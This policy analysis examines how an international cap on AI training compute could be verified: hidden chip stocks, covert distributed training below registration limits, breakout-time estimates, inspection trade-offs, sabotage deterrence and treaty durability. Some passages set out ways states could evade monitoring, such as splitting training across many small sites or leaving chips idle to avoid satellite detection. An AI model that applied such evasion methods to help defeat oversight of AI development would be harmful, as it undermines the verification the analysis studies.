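Smuggled chips aren't necessarily hidden from the Chinese government, which doesn't forbid their sale. If China joined an agreement, it could declare them, but it might not know where they all are, and owners who had bought them through front companies might be reluctant to report them. Inspectors who found 2,000 undeclared chips would have to decide whether they had caught a state cheating or a company hiding an old purchase. An amnesty for owners who declared their chips at the start of the agreement would probably help, because it would make any chips found later more suspicious.

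### How much a state could hide

In Plan A, the AI Futures Project gives an 80 percent chance that China could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing capacity without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The estimate assumes that China competently diverts chips, starting a year before the deal, and that the United States competently carries out the plan's tracking policies.

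A share of 0.1 to 1.4 percent would be between 20,000 and 280,000 of today's 20.2 million H100-equivalents. In the plan's scenario, the world has about 200 million by the start of 2029, and the same share would be 200,000 to 2.8 million. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes the plan as finding 98.5 percent of existing chips and assuming that China has hidden the other 1.5 percent, which is just above the top of that range.

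This answers a different question from Koopmanschap and Barten's, so it is not necessarily more reassuring than their conclusion. They ask how large a single facility could be and still escape a search, and they don't say how likely it is that one exists. The AI Futures Project estimates how much compute one country could divert in total, across any number of sites. A stock of 280,000 H100-equivalents could consist of 28 facilities of 10,000 each, each within the range that Koopmanschap and Barten say nobody can rule out. Their upper bound of about a million is also higher because it includes every chip in the world without a known owner, most of which probably belong to ordinary companies.

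Epoch AI's smuggling estimate counts chips that entered China illegally over several years, whether or not anyone concealed them afterward. It is about 3 percent of the world's stock, twice the upper end of the AI Futures Project's range. The difference is plausible because the smugglers faced an underfunded agency, whereas the project assumes a government that makes tracking chips a high priority. If American enforcement stayed as weak as it has been, the project's range would probably be too low.

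The AI Futures Project's figure is therefore best read as an estimate of what good enforcement might achieve. Its members disagreed about covert projects while writing the plan and still consider the estimate very uncertain. An 80 percent interval also leaves a one-in-five chance that the true share lies outside it. A government planning its defense would also want to know what happens if the share is 3 or 5 percent.

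### Small clusters that train together

Koopmanschap and Barten's breaking point applies to one facility at a time. It is less reassuring because low-communication training may allow many small facilities to do the work of a large one. MIRI's draft agreement requires owners to register any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents. That threshold is about 1/600 the size of the facilities that satellites can reliably find.

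The original definition treated chips as one cluster if they were in the same place, had a combined connection faster than 25 gigabits a second, or worked together over a network, so it already prohibited secretly linking many small sites. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that this was hard to enforce because each site could stay below the registration limit, and if inspectors found one, its owner could deny that it was part of anything larger.

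MIRI reviewed published experiments on distributed training and built a simulator to predict how well such training would work across many more sites. MIRI then amended the definition so that owners must also register any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s.

The memory limit matters for chips that have a lot of memory for their speed. Nvidia's older A100 can have as much memory as an H100 but is less than a third as fast, so the original definition allowed 50 of them at an unregistered site, while the new one allows 16. MIRI estimates that the amendment nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model this way and multiplies the number of sites needed by five.

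More sites mean more chances of exposure. If each site had a one-in-10,000 chance of being found in a year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one was found would be 33 percent with 4,000 sites and 86 percent with 20,000. MIRI expects such an operation to need tens of thousands of sites, with technicians visiting each one, and thinks it very unlikely that all the technicians would keep quiet. MIRI also relies on the parties having located most chips at the start, which would make it hard to assemble so many in secret.

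MIRI's argument is persuasive for a network of that size but less so for a smaller one. The simulator extrapolates from experiments to untested scales, and better training methods would reduce the number of sites needed. Finding one site also may not expose the rest. A site below both limits is legal if it operates alone, so inspectors would need evidence that it was working with others.

The amendment also affects honest owners. A standard server with eight AMD MI300X chips counts as about 11 H100-equivalents, which is below the original limit, but its 1,536 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory would bring it under the new definition. A university department or small company that bought one would have to register it and accept monitoring.

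## How long breakout would take, and how the estimate changes

A cluster that a state hides or redirects is dangerous only if it can produce the forbidden model before other states notice and respond. Dividing the compute needed to train the model by the cluster's computing speed gives a rough estimate of how long production would take. The same calculation shows that a cap on training runs offers less protection than it seems to.

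### A worked example

Suppose the forbidden capability takes 10^28 FLOP of training with today's methods. Nobody knows the real figure, and this one is only an illustration. It is twenty times the largest known training run, and developers would reach it around mid-2027 if their runs kept growing fivefold a year. Each H100-equivalent performs 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s in use, or 40 percent of its peak. If C is the endpoint in FLOP and R is the combined rate of the defector's chips, the breakout time is

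T = C ÷ R

Breakout would take about two weeks using all 20 million H100-equivalents in the world. It would take about six months for a large covert project with 1.5 million, about eight years for a cluster of 100,000, and about 79 years for one of 10,000.

An open breakout would take at least two weeks even for a state that controlled the whole stock of chips, and no state does. A state with half of them would need a month. China, which had roughly two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, would have needed five months.

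The cap on training runs doesn't appear in this formula. Whether an agreement forbids runs above 10^24 FLOP or above 10^27, a defector that trains from scratch has to perform the same 10^28 operations on the same chips. A cap on runs that leaves every chip in service therefore gives little protection against open breakout. Other states would know at once, but they would have only weeks or months to agree on a response and make it work, whereas American negotiators wanted a year in the case of Iran.

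That time is also shrinking. Computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to a November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Publications*. After another year at that rate, the two weeks would fall to less than six days. To keep a defector using today's methods a full year from reaching 10^28 FLOP, an agreement would have to limit it to fewer than about 800,000 H100-equivalents, or 4 percent of the current world stock.

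A cap on training runs still makes a large secret run an unmistakable breach, and it stops states from accumulating strong models that a defector could start from.

### Better methods during the breakout

Eight years for 100,000 chips sounds safe, but only if nobody finds better ways to train. Algorithmic progress lowers the compute needed for a given capability, and a patient defector can benefit from it for years. Suppose the requirement falls threefold each year, which corresponds to a continuous rate *g* of ln 3, or about 1.1 a year. After *t* years, one operation achieves as much as e^(*gt*) operations do today. The breakout ends when the total, counted in today's operations, reaches C:

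R × (e^(*g*T) − 1) ÷ *g* = C

Solving for T gives

T = ln(1 + *g*C/R) ÷ *g*

where C/R is the earlier answer in years. The eight years become about two, and the 79 years become about four. Small clusters gain the most because they have the longest to wait. Open breakout hardly changes, since it is over before methods can improve much.

The formula assumes that a defector can adopt each improvement in the middle of a run. A developer may instead have to choose its methods before it starts, in which case it can finish sooner by waiting for better ones. With 100,000 chips and threefold yearly progress, the fastest plan is to wait almost two years and then train for eleven months, finishing in just under three years. For most of that time the chips would sit idle, drawing no power and giving off no heat that a satellite could detect.

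The choice of endpoint matters most for open breakout. With threefold progress, 100,000 chips would need about seven months to reach 10^27 FLOP, two years to reach 10^28 and four years to reach 10^29. All 20 million chips would need a day and a half, two weeks and four months to reach the same three levels. If the dangerous level were a tenth of what the negotiators had assumed, they would lose some of their warning of a small hidden project, but almost all their time to respond to an open breakout.

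### What the formula leaves out

Some of the factors this estimate leaves out would slow breakout. One is the experiments that come before a final run, many of which fail. If the final run used only a fifth of the defector's compute, open breakout would take ten weeks instead of two. The world's chips are also spread across many buildings, and no developer is known to have trained one model on more than a small fraction of those chips. Data could run short too. At the same ratio of tokens to parameters as in the trillion-parameter example, a run of 10^28 FLOP would need 170 trillion tokens, ten times as many as that example, and the defector might have to generate much of that text with other models. The defector would also need some of the few people who have managed training on this scale.

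Breakout would be much faster if the defector started from stolen weights or from a strong model it had trained before the agreement. If that model needed only another 10^26 FLOP of training to reach the forbidden capability, 100,000 chips would finish in 29 days instead of eight years.

### How fast methods are improving

The cost of training AI doesn't necessarily fall as fast as the price of using it, though people often confuse the two. *The Price of Progress* (2025), which draws on data from Epoch AI and the testing company Artificial Analysis, finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has dropped five- to tenfold a year. Some of that drop comes from competition and cheaper hardware. Counting only open models, to remove the effects of competition, and adjusting for hardware prices leaves a drop of about threefold a year. That is still a drop in the cost of running models.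 A developer can make answers cheaper by spending more on training, so a defector can't assume that its own training run will get cheaper at the same rate.

MIRI and many others also use a figure of about threefold a year for the fall in compute needed to train a given model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 and, at that rate, would need only about 1,000 in 2024. A dollar also buys about 1.3 times as much computing each year, so the cost of training a given model falls about fourfold a year.

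Newer estimates vary widely. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by Anson Ho, surveys published figures whose error bars run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Ho's best guess is tenfold, with an 80 percent interval from twofold to fiftyfold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also gives a median of about tenfold when it compares individual models directly, but calls that method quite unreliable. Lifland's *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* estimates 6.3-fold.

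The lowest and highest estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, holds the data and model size fixed and finds a gain of only 1.6-fold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the least training compute any model has needed to match each level of capability, including levels that others reached first. A covert project would use better data if it could get them, and would often be repeating what a leader had already done, so Gundlach's figure is probably too low for such a project. MIRI's figure may be too high for a project trying to surpass every existing model.

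The table applies four of these rates to the illustrative endpoint of 10^28 FLOP.

| H100-equivalents | No progress | 1.6-fold a year | 3-fold | 10-fold | 60-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 2 weeks | 2 weeks | 2 weeks | 2 weeks | 2 weeks |
| 1.5 million | 6 months | 6 months | 5 months | 4 months | 3 months |
| 100,000 | 8 years | 3.3 years | 2.1 years | 1.3 years | 10 months |
| 10,000 | 79 years | 8 years | 4 years | 2.3 years | 1.4 years |

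Better data would narrow the range only somewhat. Companies often keep their training compute secret, few benchmarks last long enough to show a trend, and too little information is public to estimate progress in post-training at all. Ho also reports a criticism of one of his own papers, that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower than the paper estimates.

### When AI does the research

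All these rates come from a period when people did most of the research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best public evidence that the pace has since changed. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data, including results for unreleased models. They estimate that, on a broad index of benchmarks, the company's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Faster growth in training compute doesn't explain this. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current speed-up.

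The finding has weak points. The estimate falls to 1.4 when models from other developers are included, and much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how strong it is.

If progress has doubled overall, training methods must be improving at more than twice the old rate, because they are only one source of progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the consequences. Cotra is at METR but had no part in the assessment. Suppose that better methods and more training compute each used to supply half of all progress, and that training compute keeps growing as before. Methods then have to improve three times as fast to double the total:

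½ × 3 + ½ × 1 = 2

Cotra thinks 2.5 to 3 times is reasonable. If *g* used to be ln 3, tripling it would turn a threefold yearly gain into a 27-fold one, and 100,000 chips would reach 10^28 FLOP in one year instead of two. A hidden project would get this benefit only if it had similar research capacity or a steady supply of other people's methods.

OpenAI's evidence is more mixed. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, September 2026) announced that the company had built an "automated research intern" that could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, and that it was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI expects bottlenecks to keep overall progress slower than its measures of coding and experiments might suggest. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's November figures, in which its agents finished 46 percent of research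 tasks that take a person two to four hours and 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but failed 75 percent of tasks that involved writing code to run models.

An agreement that caps training would still let states use their existing models for research. States that stopped today would keep AI systems that already speed up the search for better methods, so *g* wouldn't necessarily return to its old value. It might even keep rising as people learned to use the same models better.

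### Whether better methods need more compute

A limit on compute might also slow algorithmic progress, though researchers disagree about how much. If the effect is strong, the limit would achieve part of what a research ban would.

One argument is that many methods bring large gains only at large scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the type of network it replaced. At 10^15 FLOP the transformer needed about a sixth of the older network's compute for the same result, and at 3 × 10^16 about a twenty-sixth. Extended to 10^23 FLOP, the trend implies an advantage of more than 20,000-fold. The paper attributes most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 to the transformer and one other change, a better balance between model size and data. Developers kept increasing their compute over that period,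 so two inventions could look like a steady stream of new ones. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that the apparent gains would have been much smaller without the increase in compute.

If that is right, progress under a fixed cap should be slower than the historical rate. But a defector would no longer obey the cap, and a method that saves little compute in permitted runs of 10^24 FLOP might save a great deal at 10^28. Research under the cap could therefore shorten breakout, and no one would be able to measure by how much.

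The evidence for this argument is thin. The experiments went no higher than 10^18 FLOP, five orders of magnitude below the scale the conclusion covers, and they left out better data and post-training. Epoch AI points out that models improved over the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely cause. DistilBERT, an early example of distillation, kept 97 percent of a larger model's ability with 3 percent of its training compute, and developers could still make savings of that kind under a cap.

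A separate argument concerns experiments. Researchers have to test their ideas on chips, so more labor helps less if the number of chips stays the same. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

rate of progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Methods improve four times as fast if labor and research compute both quadruple, but only about 2.1 times as fast if labor alone does. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic would have had good reason to give its faster researchers more chips. Accounting for those extra chips cuts AI's share of the speed-up to less than half, which he thinks strengthens the case for limiting research compute. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* similarly estimates that researchers working four times as fast would speed up overall AI progress only 1.75-fold.

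A covert project with the same labor but a hundredth of the research compute would improve its methods at about an eighth of the normal rate. A threefold yearly gain would shrink to about 15 percent, and 100,000 chips would need more than five years to reach 10^28 FLOP instead of two. The slowdown mostly disappears if the project can copy methods that others have developed on larger clusters.

Automated researchers might also learn to get more from each experiment, for example by testing ideas on smaller models. Epoch AI finds the evidence for a compute bottleneck suggestive but shaky. Coordination may be another obstacle, since millions of AI researchers would have to divide up their work and combine the results. A July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress* argues that this could hold back progress even after research is fully automated. Having fewer chips would probably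 slow research, but negotiators shouldn't count on that to stop it.

### Lower caps and restricted research

The simplest response to algorithmic progress is to lower the cap on a schedule. If methods improve threefold a year, a cap of 10^24 FLOP would have to fall to about 3 × 10^23 after one year and 10^23 after two. This would keep the best permitted model at roughly the same capability, so a defector's starting point wouldn't improve. But breakout time would still shrink, and after two years of such progress the same 20 million chips could reach the forbidden capability in about 39 hours.

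Inspectors would also have to watch smaller and smaller clusters. MIRI's limit of 16 H100-equivalents would have to drop to five after a year, fewer than two after two years, and less than one after three. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous and that it is unclear whether anyone could monitor them.

They would therefore restrict the research itself, partly because of steady progress and partly because a single invention can overturn an estimate with little warning. The transformer, for example, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. Somebody might also develop a different kind of AI that needs far less compute than today's, and no FLOP limit would cover it.

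The ban would cover work toward more capable general models, along with research that could undermine verification. Scher and colleagues think it could work because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Governments would interview them, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. Inspectors would also check that medium-sized training runs used only methods from an approved list, since an unfamiliar method would suggest someone had been doing forbidden research. MIRI adds in a later post that members would forbid their citizens from funding, teaching or supervising such work abroad, and would pay former AI developers to move into safer fields.

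Of these measures, only a research ban acts directly on *g*. It would help most against small hidden clusters, which depend on years of improvement and on methods that leak from elsewhere. Even a leaky ban could help, because it would force a covert project to do its own experiments on the few chips it has. But a ban would not lengthen an open breakout that already takes two weeks; it would only keep that time from shrinking as methods improve. It would also be harder to verify once AI systems could do the research, and Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

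### Fewer chips

Open breakout takes longer only if the defector has fewer chips or can't keep them. Scher and colleagues consider the objection that their plan leaves too many chips in place. They say a defector might need a decade or more to rebuild if states dismantled the existing chips and the factories that make them. They choose the more permissive plan because it lets people keep using today's AI, and they are optimistic that strong verification and the will to enforce the agreement would stop a rogue state.

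That answer is reasonable for a small country with few chips, but much less convincing for the United States or China. Each could have enough chips to finish in weeks or months, and their nuclear weapons would make other states hesitate to use force. MIRI's draft also requires a withdrawing state to help neutralize its large clusters over twelve months, but a state that left to build the forbidden model would have no reason to comply.

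States could reduce their stock of chips without scrapping all of it. An agreement that left each major power with 800,000 H100-equivalents would give a year's warning in the illustrative case, as long as methods did not improve. If methods improved threefold during that year, the limit would have to be about 435,000 from the start to give the same warning. States would have to give up most of the services that AI now provides, or put the remaining chips where a defector couldn't use them.

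### More chips and slower methods

The AI Futures Project's Plan A would do almost the opposite, letting the declared stock grow to about 200 million H100-equivalents while sharply slowing the improvement of training methods. AI would still advance, but mostly through added compute. The plan restricts methods more tightly than chips because a covert project can copy methods, which spread through papers, employees and theft. It can't copy chips, and states can count and guard them.

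An example shows the plan's benefit. Suppose states want the declared projects to have nine times as much effective compute in two years. They could expand from 20 million chips to 180 million and leave methods unchanged, or keep 20 million chips and let methods improve ninefold. Open breakout would take about 39 hours either way. But a hidden cluster of 100,000 chips would still need eight years in the first case, and under eleven months in the second if it learned the new methods.

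Extra compute would also let developers choose safer methods that are less efficient. For example, they might keep models reasoning in text that people can read and check, even if a less transparent method gave the same capability for less compute.

The plan's openness makes it more important that algorithms improve slowly, because covert projects could use the methods that are shared. One option would make all training code public so that outside experts could judge whether the rules were sensible. A member of the project estimates that covert projects could use about 38 percent of all progress in capabilities under this option, compared with 7 percent if states kept methods tightly secured.

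Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could automate its own development, objects that the plan accumulates "dry tinder", a large stock of compute that its owners may not use for the most dangerous research but could redirect almost at once if the deal collapsed. At 200 million H100-equivalents, the world's chips could perform 10^28 operations in about 35 hours. They could also run huge numbers of AI researchers. Epoch AI's *Publications* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, much faster than its raw computing power. Limiting compute instead of methods would leave less to redirect and might be easier to enforce.

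The plan treats the danger as real and would reduce it by choosing where the chips go. The United States would build its new data centers in Mongolia, next to China, and China would build its own in Canada, next to the United States. Neither country could defend its data centers there against the other. If the deal broke down, each side would destroy its own data centers as it left, or the other side would attack them. Both would fall back on smaller reserves of chips, with sizes agreed in advance to reflect the balance of power before the deal. Data centers far from the rival would be worse, according to the plan, because the two sides might fight over them or leave them running.

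This answers Davidson only if the destruction is quick and certain. If each side had 100 million H100-equivalents, a defector could finish the illustrative run in about three days, so its rival would have to decide on an attack and carry it out within that time. Someone might also disable the demolition charges in secret, and Mongolia and Canada would have to agree to host the targets. Larger stocks also make verification harder. A hidden cluster of 100,000 chips is 0.5 percent of a stock of 20 million but only 0.05 percent of 200 million, so inspectors would need to account for the chips ten times as precisely.

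The choice depends on whether a secret project or a collapse of the deal is the greater danger. Members of the AI Futures Project put the chance of such a deal breaking down or seriously degrading within ten years at about 50 percent, and the chance of a covert project overtaking it at about 20 percent. These are guesses, but they make the dry tinder objection harder to dismiss, because growing the stock protects against a covert project, which they consider less likely, but makes a collapse more dangerous unless the data centers are destroyed in time.

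## Why states might refuse or abandon the limit

Most attempts to limit weapons never produce an agreement. When two rivals both arm, they often end up about as strong relative to each other as before, but poorer, so both should want an agreement to stop. The usual explanation for why they don't reach one is that each expects the other to cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, consider this explanation incomplete, because a state that wants to show it is complying could let its rival inspect it. They ask why states so rarely allow such inspections.

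### Enough access to catch a cheater but not to help an attacker

Coe and Vaynman argue that inspectors learn more than whether a state is complying. Someone who checks a military base for forbidden missiles also learns how to attack the base. Inspections therefore have to meet two requirements. They must reveal enough to make cheating too risky (the transparency requirement), but not so much that the inspecting state would do better to attack or arm than to keep the agreement (the security requirement).

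In their model, one state might arm in secret. The other watches it and can respond with an attack, sanctions or a buildup of its own. The first state complies if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

Here λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds within a given period, and τ is the chance that the other state detects an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded. S is the largest reward the other state can offer for compliance. W is what the first state could get once armed, V is what punishment would leave it with, k is the cost of arming, and δ is the discount factor, which is below 1. The left side is the reward a cheater can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. For AI, a shorter breakout time means a larger λ, so inspectors have to get better at detecting breaches.

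A short breakout time does not by itself rule out an agreement. If inspections revealed nothing of military use, some agreement would always be possible, no matter how fast one side could arm or how slowly the other could respond. Without an agreement the fast side would arm anyway, so its rival would lose nothing by signing. This result is less reassuring for AI, because a state that had stopped its research or dismantled its chips would face a breakout in a worse position than if it had never signed.

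A simplified example shows how inspections can fail both requirements. Suppose keeping the agreement is worth 10 to each side. The inspected state gets 30 if it cheats successfully and nothing if inspectors catch it, which they do with probability *p*. It complies only if

30 × (1 − *p*) ≤ 10

so *p* must be at least 67 percent. The inspecting state could break the agreement and use what it has learned, for instance to plan a strike. Suppose this is worth 4 + 8*p* if few other secrets are near the inspected equipment, and 4 + 12*p* if there are many.

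| Chance of detecting cheating | Value of cheating | Value of exploiting inspections, few secrets nearby | Value of exploiting inspections, many secrets nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15 | 8 | 10 |
| 60% | 12 | 8.8 | 11.2 |
| 70% | 9 | 9.6 | 12.4 |
| 80% | 6 | 10.4 | 13.6 |

The agreement holds only if neither state can get a payoff above 10 by breaking it. If there are few secrets nearby, any detection rate from 67 to 75 percent meets this condition. If there are many, the inspecting state would break the agreement at any rate above 50 percent and the inspected state would break it at any rate below 67 percent, so no detection rate keeps both states in the agreement.

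Privacy-preserving methods could help by reducing what inspectors learn beyond whether a state is complying. States could also make cheating less rewarding. If successful cheating were worth 18 instead of 30, a detection rate of 44 percent would deter it, and rates from 44 to 50 percent would work even when there are many secrets near what is being inspected.

In one of Coe and Vaynman's cases, Iraq had suspended its weapons programs by 1996 but still obstructed inspectors, because Saddam Hussein's government believed the United States would use the inspectors' findings to help overthrow it. Outsiders were never sure the programs had ended, which contributed to the 2003 invasion. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses, while France refused to accept general limits without them. The great powers did limit battleships, which they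 could monitor through espionage. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered weapons that each side could monitor on its own.

These cases fit the theory well, and their arms races account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. But a government that doesn't want an agreement can also use a fear of spies as a respectable excuse, so this fear may have been the real obstacle less often than the record suggests.

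### What inspectors could learn in a data center

The severity of the trade-off depends on how closely inspectors have to look and which other secrets are in the building. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing fissile material with a ban on turning it into weapons. Production is slow and takes place in a few large plants. Weaponization is quick, small in scale, and could happen on many military bases, so inspectors would need far more access to rule it out.

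A large training run is more like producing fissile material, while post-training and research on better methods are more like weaponization. This favors a cap on large runs over a ban on research, which would require inspectors to know what thousands of people and AI systems were working on. It also suggests the trade-off will get worse as post-training and research account for more of a model's ability.

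A state risks less by admitting inspectors when civilian companies run the sites and a free press already reports on much of what inspectors would see. Private companies own many of today's largest AI clusters, which should make inspections easier to accept. If governments move the most advanced work into military facilities, inspectors would have to enter those, so waiting could make an agreement harder to reach. China's government conceals more than the American one, so by this reasoning it risks more from inspections, though American laboratories probably have more valuable training methods to lose.

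The last factor is how much a state would gain by cheating successfully. Coe and Vaynman note that limiting a capable state to a hundred nuclear weapons requires less monitoring than limiting it to zero, because one extra weapon matters less. A compute cap may be more like the limit of zero, because states would adopt it out of fear that a model above the cap could be decisive, and the same belief would make a single successful breach very tempting.

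### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

Daley argues that better monitoring technology, which should ease the problem, can also make it worse. An AI system that can find a forbidden run in a cluster's records may also be able to infer how often a laboratory experiments or how reliable a country's computers are, especially if it combines the records with satellite images, hiring data and publications. A rival can keep the records and analyze them again with next year's systems. The inspected state therefore has to guard against what its rival might eventually infer, but withholding access leaves more doubt about whether it is complying.

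Domestic opponents can then exploit the doubt by presenting every imaginable way to cheat as proof that nobody could verify the agreement, and by demanding more inspection before they consent. Daley expects some of these demands to be "killer amendments masquerading as engineering requirements". More inspection revives the fear of spying, and the cycle repeats. The 1963 dispute over whether to have three inspections or seven involved both opponents' demands for more inspection and the fear of spying.

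The espionage concern depends on how much information the monitoring leaks. If each check reveals only a yes or no, a rival can learn little from it even with better analysis, though it can still learn a lot from satellites and spies. The political concern is harder to answer, because opponents can make their case with just a plausible story about a leak or evasion, even if neither has happened.

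Daley proposes that agencies, laboratories and outside scientists start testing candidate verification systems together before governments take fixed positions. They would agree on the attack scenarios in advance and report the remaining uncertainty as a range. The Group of Scientific Experts did similar work for two decades, developing and testing methods that the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests later adopted. For AI, development and testing would have to move much faster. Joint testing wouldn't end the political argument, but it would make it harder for governments to invent a new technical objection each time they neared an agreement.

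Standards may also slip after a treaty takes effect. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank skeptical of arms control, argues that the United States is usually reluctant to call out violations because it wants to protect negotiations, and that it keeps observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped. Reagan's accusations about Soviet nuclear tests are a counterexample, but the concern is reasonable for a compute cap because much of the evidence would be ambiguous and an accusation could restart the race.

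### Why the leader would stop

Everything so far assumes that both sides want an agreement. A state that expects a lasting and decisive lead would have no reason to accept a cap, or even the advance warning that Daley proposes.

Analysts disagree about whether a lasting lead in AI is possible. RAND describes one view in which rivals imitate and invest until the leader's advantage is gone, with only the timing uncertain. In the other view, artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as people, might let the leader entrench its position permanently. The record so far favors the first view, since models that anyone can download have stayed within months of the best. But that record is weak evidence about a period when AI does most of the research, because a lead of a few months could then grow.

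The arithmetic that Petrie and colleagues used for a defector also shows what might persuade a leader. Suppose the leader has a 90 percent chance of winning the race, winning is worth 1.5 times as much as an agreement, and a catastrophe is worth nothing. If racing carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, it is worth

0.9 × 0.9 × 1.5 ≈ 1.2

which is better than the agreement's value of 1. Any reply to the leader's objection has to change one of these numbers.

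If the American and Chinese governments both think they are winning, each will see an agreement as giving up a victory. Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted AI talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the advantage. Washington has its own reason for confidence, since American companies have most of the world's AI chips. No state can be sure it will win, because governments can't see their rivals' unreleased models and stolen weights or methods could quickly erase a lead. But this uncertainty makes an agreement more likely only if it makes states cautious.

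Another reply is that all sides would lose if an AI system escaped human control, so the leader should fear its own success. In the example, racing stops being worthwhile when the leader puts the risk of catastrophe at 26 percent or more. If winning were worth three times as much as an agreement, the threshold would be 63 percent. The agreement may also be dangerous. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped write Plan A, still sees roughly a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe under that plan. If the leader accepted that figure, it would prefer the agreement only if it put the risk of racing above 37 percent. Some researchers believe the risk is that high, but few governments have acted as if they agree. A leader may also hurry because it thinks it would handle the danger better than its rival.

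Another reply is that a rival facing permanent defeat would turn to sabotage before it lost. In the example, a threat of sabotage that cut the leader's chance of winning from 90 percent to below 74 percent would make the agreement the better choice, even with a 10 percent risk of catastrophe. The advantage of this reply over the other two is that the leader can accept it without doubting its own abilities or fearing its own AI, though it does need to believe that the sabotage would work.

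A rival could also offer the leader better terms, such as a larger share of the chips. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a stronger state gets a more favorable settlement and still saves the cost of the race. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, a critique of Plan A, Friedman doubts that any terms would suit both sides. Friedman expects Washington to reject Plan A because it lets Chinese companies catch up, but an agreement that preserved a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment. Unequal terms can work for a time, as they did for Japan in the naval treaty of 1922. If the leader went on to win the race, it could also break any promise to share the gains, since nobody would be strong enough to enforce it.

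### Sabotage instead of a cap

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that threats of sabotage can restrain states without an agreed cap. They call this arrangement "mutual assured AI malfunction". If one state tries to dominate the others through AI, its rivals sabotage the project. The rivals start with spying and covert cyberattacks that ruin training runs, and physically attack data centers if necessary. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the great powers are already in roughly this position. They want states to make it more stable by explaining in advance how they would escalate and by building data centers away from cities.

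Sabotage is attractive mainly because it doesn't require the leading state's consent. It also needs no inspectors, registry or treaty vote. But it has several weaknesses as a source of stopping points.

A state has to know what would provoke an attack, but "a bid for dominance" is at least as vague as a ban on dangerous AI, so a state could cross its rival's line without knowing where it was. The rival would have to recognize a threatening project from intelligence alone, and training a model, serving customers and automating research can all look alike from outside.

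An attack also has to come early and have lasting effects. Daley points out that discovering a run after the developer has trained and copied the model provides information but no warning. A cyberattack that spoiled a month-long run might delay the developer by only a month. Destroying the data center would take longer to undo, but the fastest-built frontier data center took about four months, and the researchers would still know how to train the model. The rival would probably have to attack repeatedly, perhaps on the territory of a nuclear power that could retaliate.

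As in Iran, attacks would probably end any inspections and drive the program into hiding, which would make a later agreement harder to verify.

Deterrence and a cap could still complement each other. A cap would provide the clear line that a threat of sabotage lacks, and the threat would give a leader a reason to respect the cap. In Coe and Vaynman's model, states without a deal resort to attacks and counter-arming, and the purpose of a deal is to avoid both. But the model also implies that the two approaches conflict. Inspectors who map a cluster's power, cooling and network also gather information that would help their state attack it. The more a state relies on sabotage, the more dangerous its inspectors become to the other side, which moves the agreement toward the last column of the table above.

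### How long an agreement might last

One member of the AI Futures Project estimates a 50 percent chance that a deal would break down or seriously degrade within ten years. This is a judgment about a kind of agreement that no states have ever made. If the risk were the same each year, it would be about 6.7 percent a year, or 29 percent over five years. The estimate also applies only if states reach a deal. Plan A puts the chance of its plan or something like it happening at 5 to 20 percent. Together, the two estimates imply a 2.5 to 10 percent chance that states reach a deal and it survives ten years in good condition.

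Earlier arms control agreements offer a rough comparison. The Washington Naval Treaty lasted 14 years. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which limited American and Soviet defenses against missiles, lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF) lasted until 2019. The United States left the nuclear deal with Iran after less than three years. New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons from 2011, expired in February 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, capping arsenals again would require serious dialogue among the nuclear powers.

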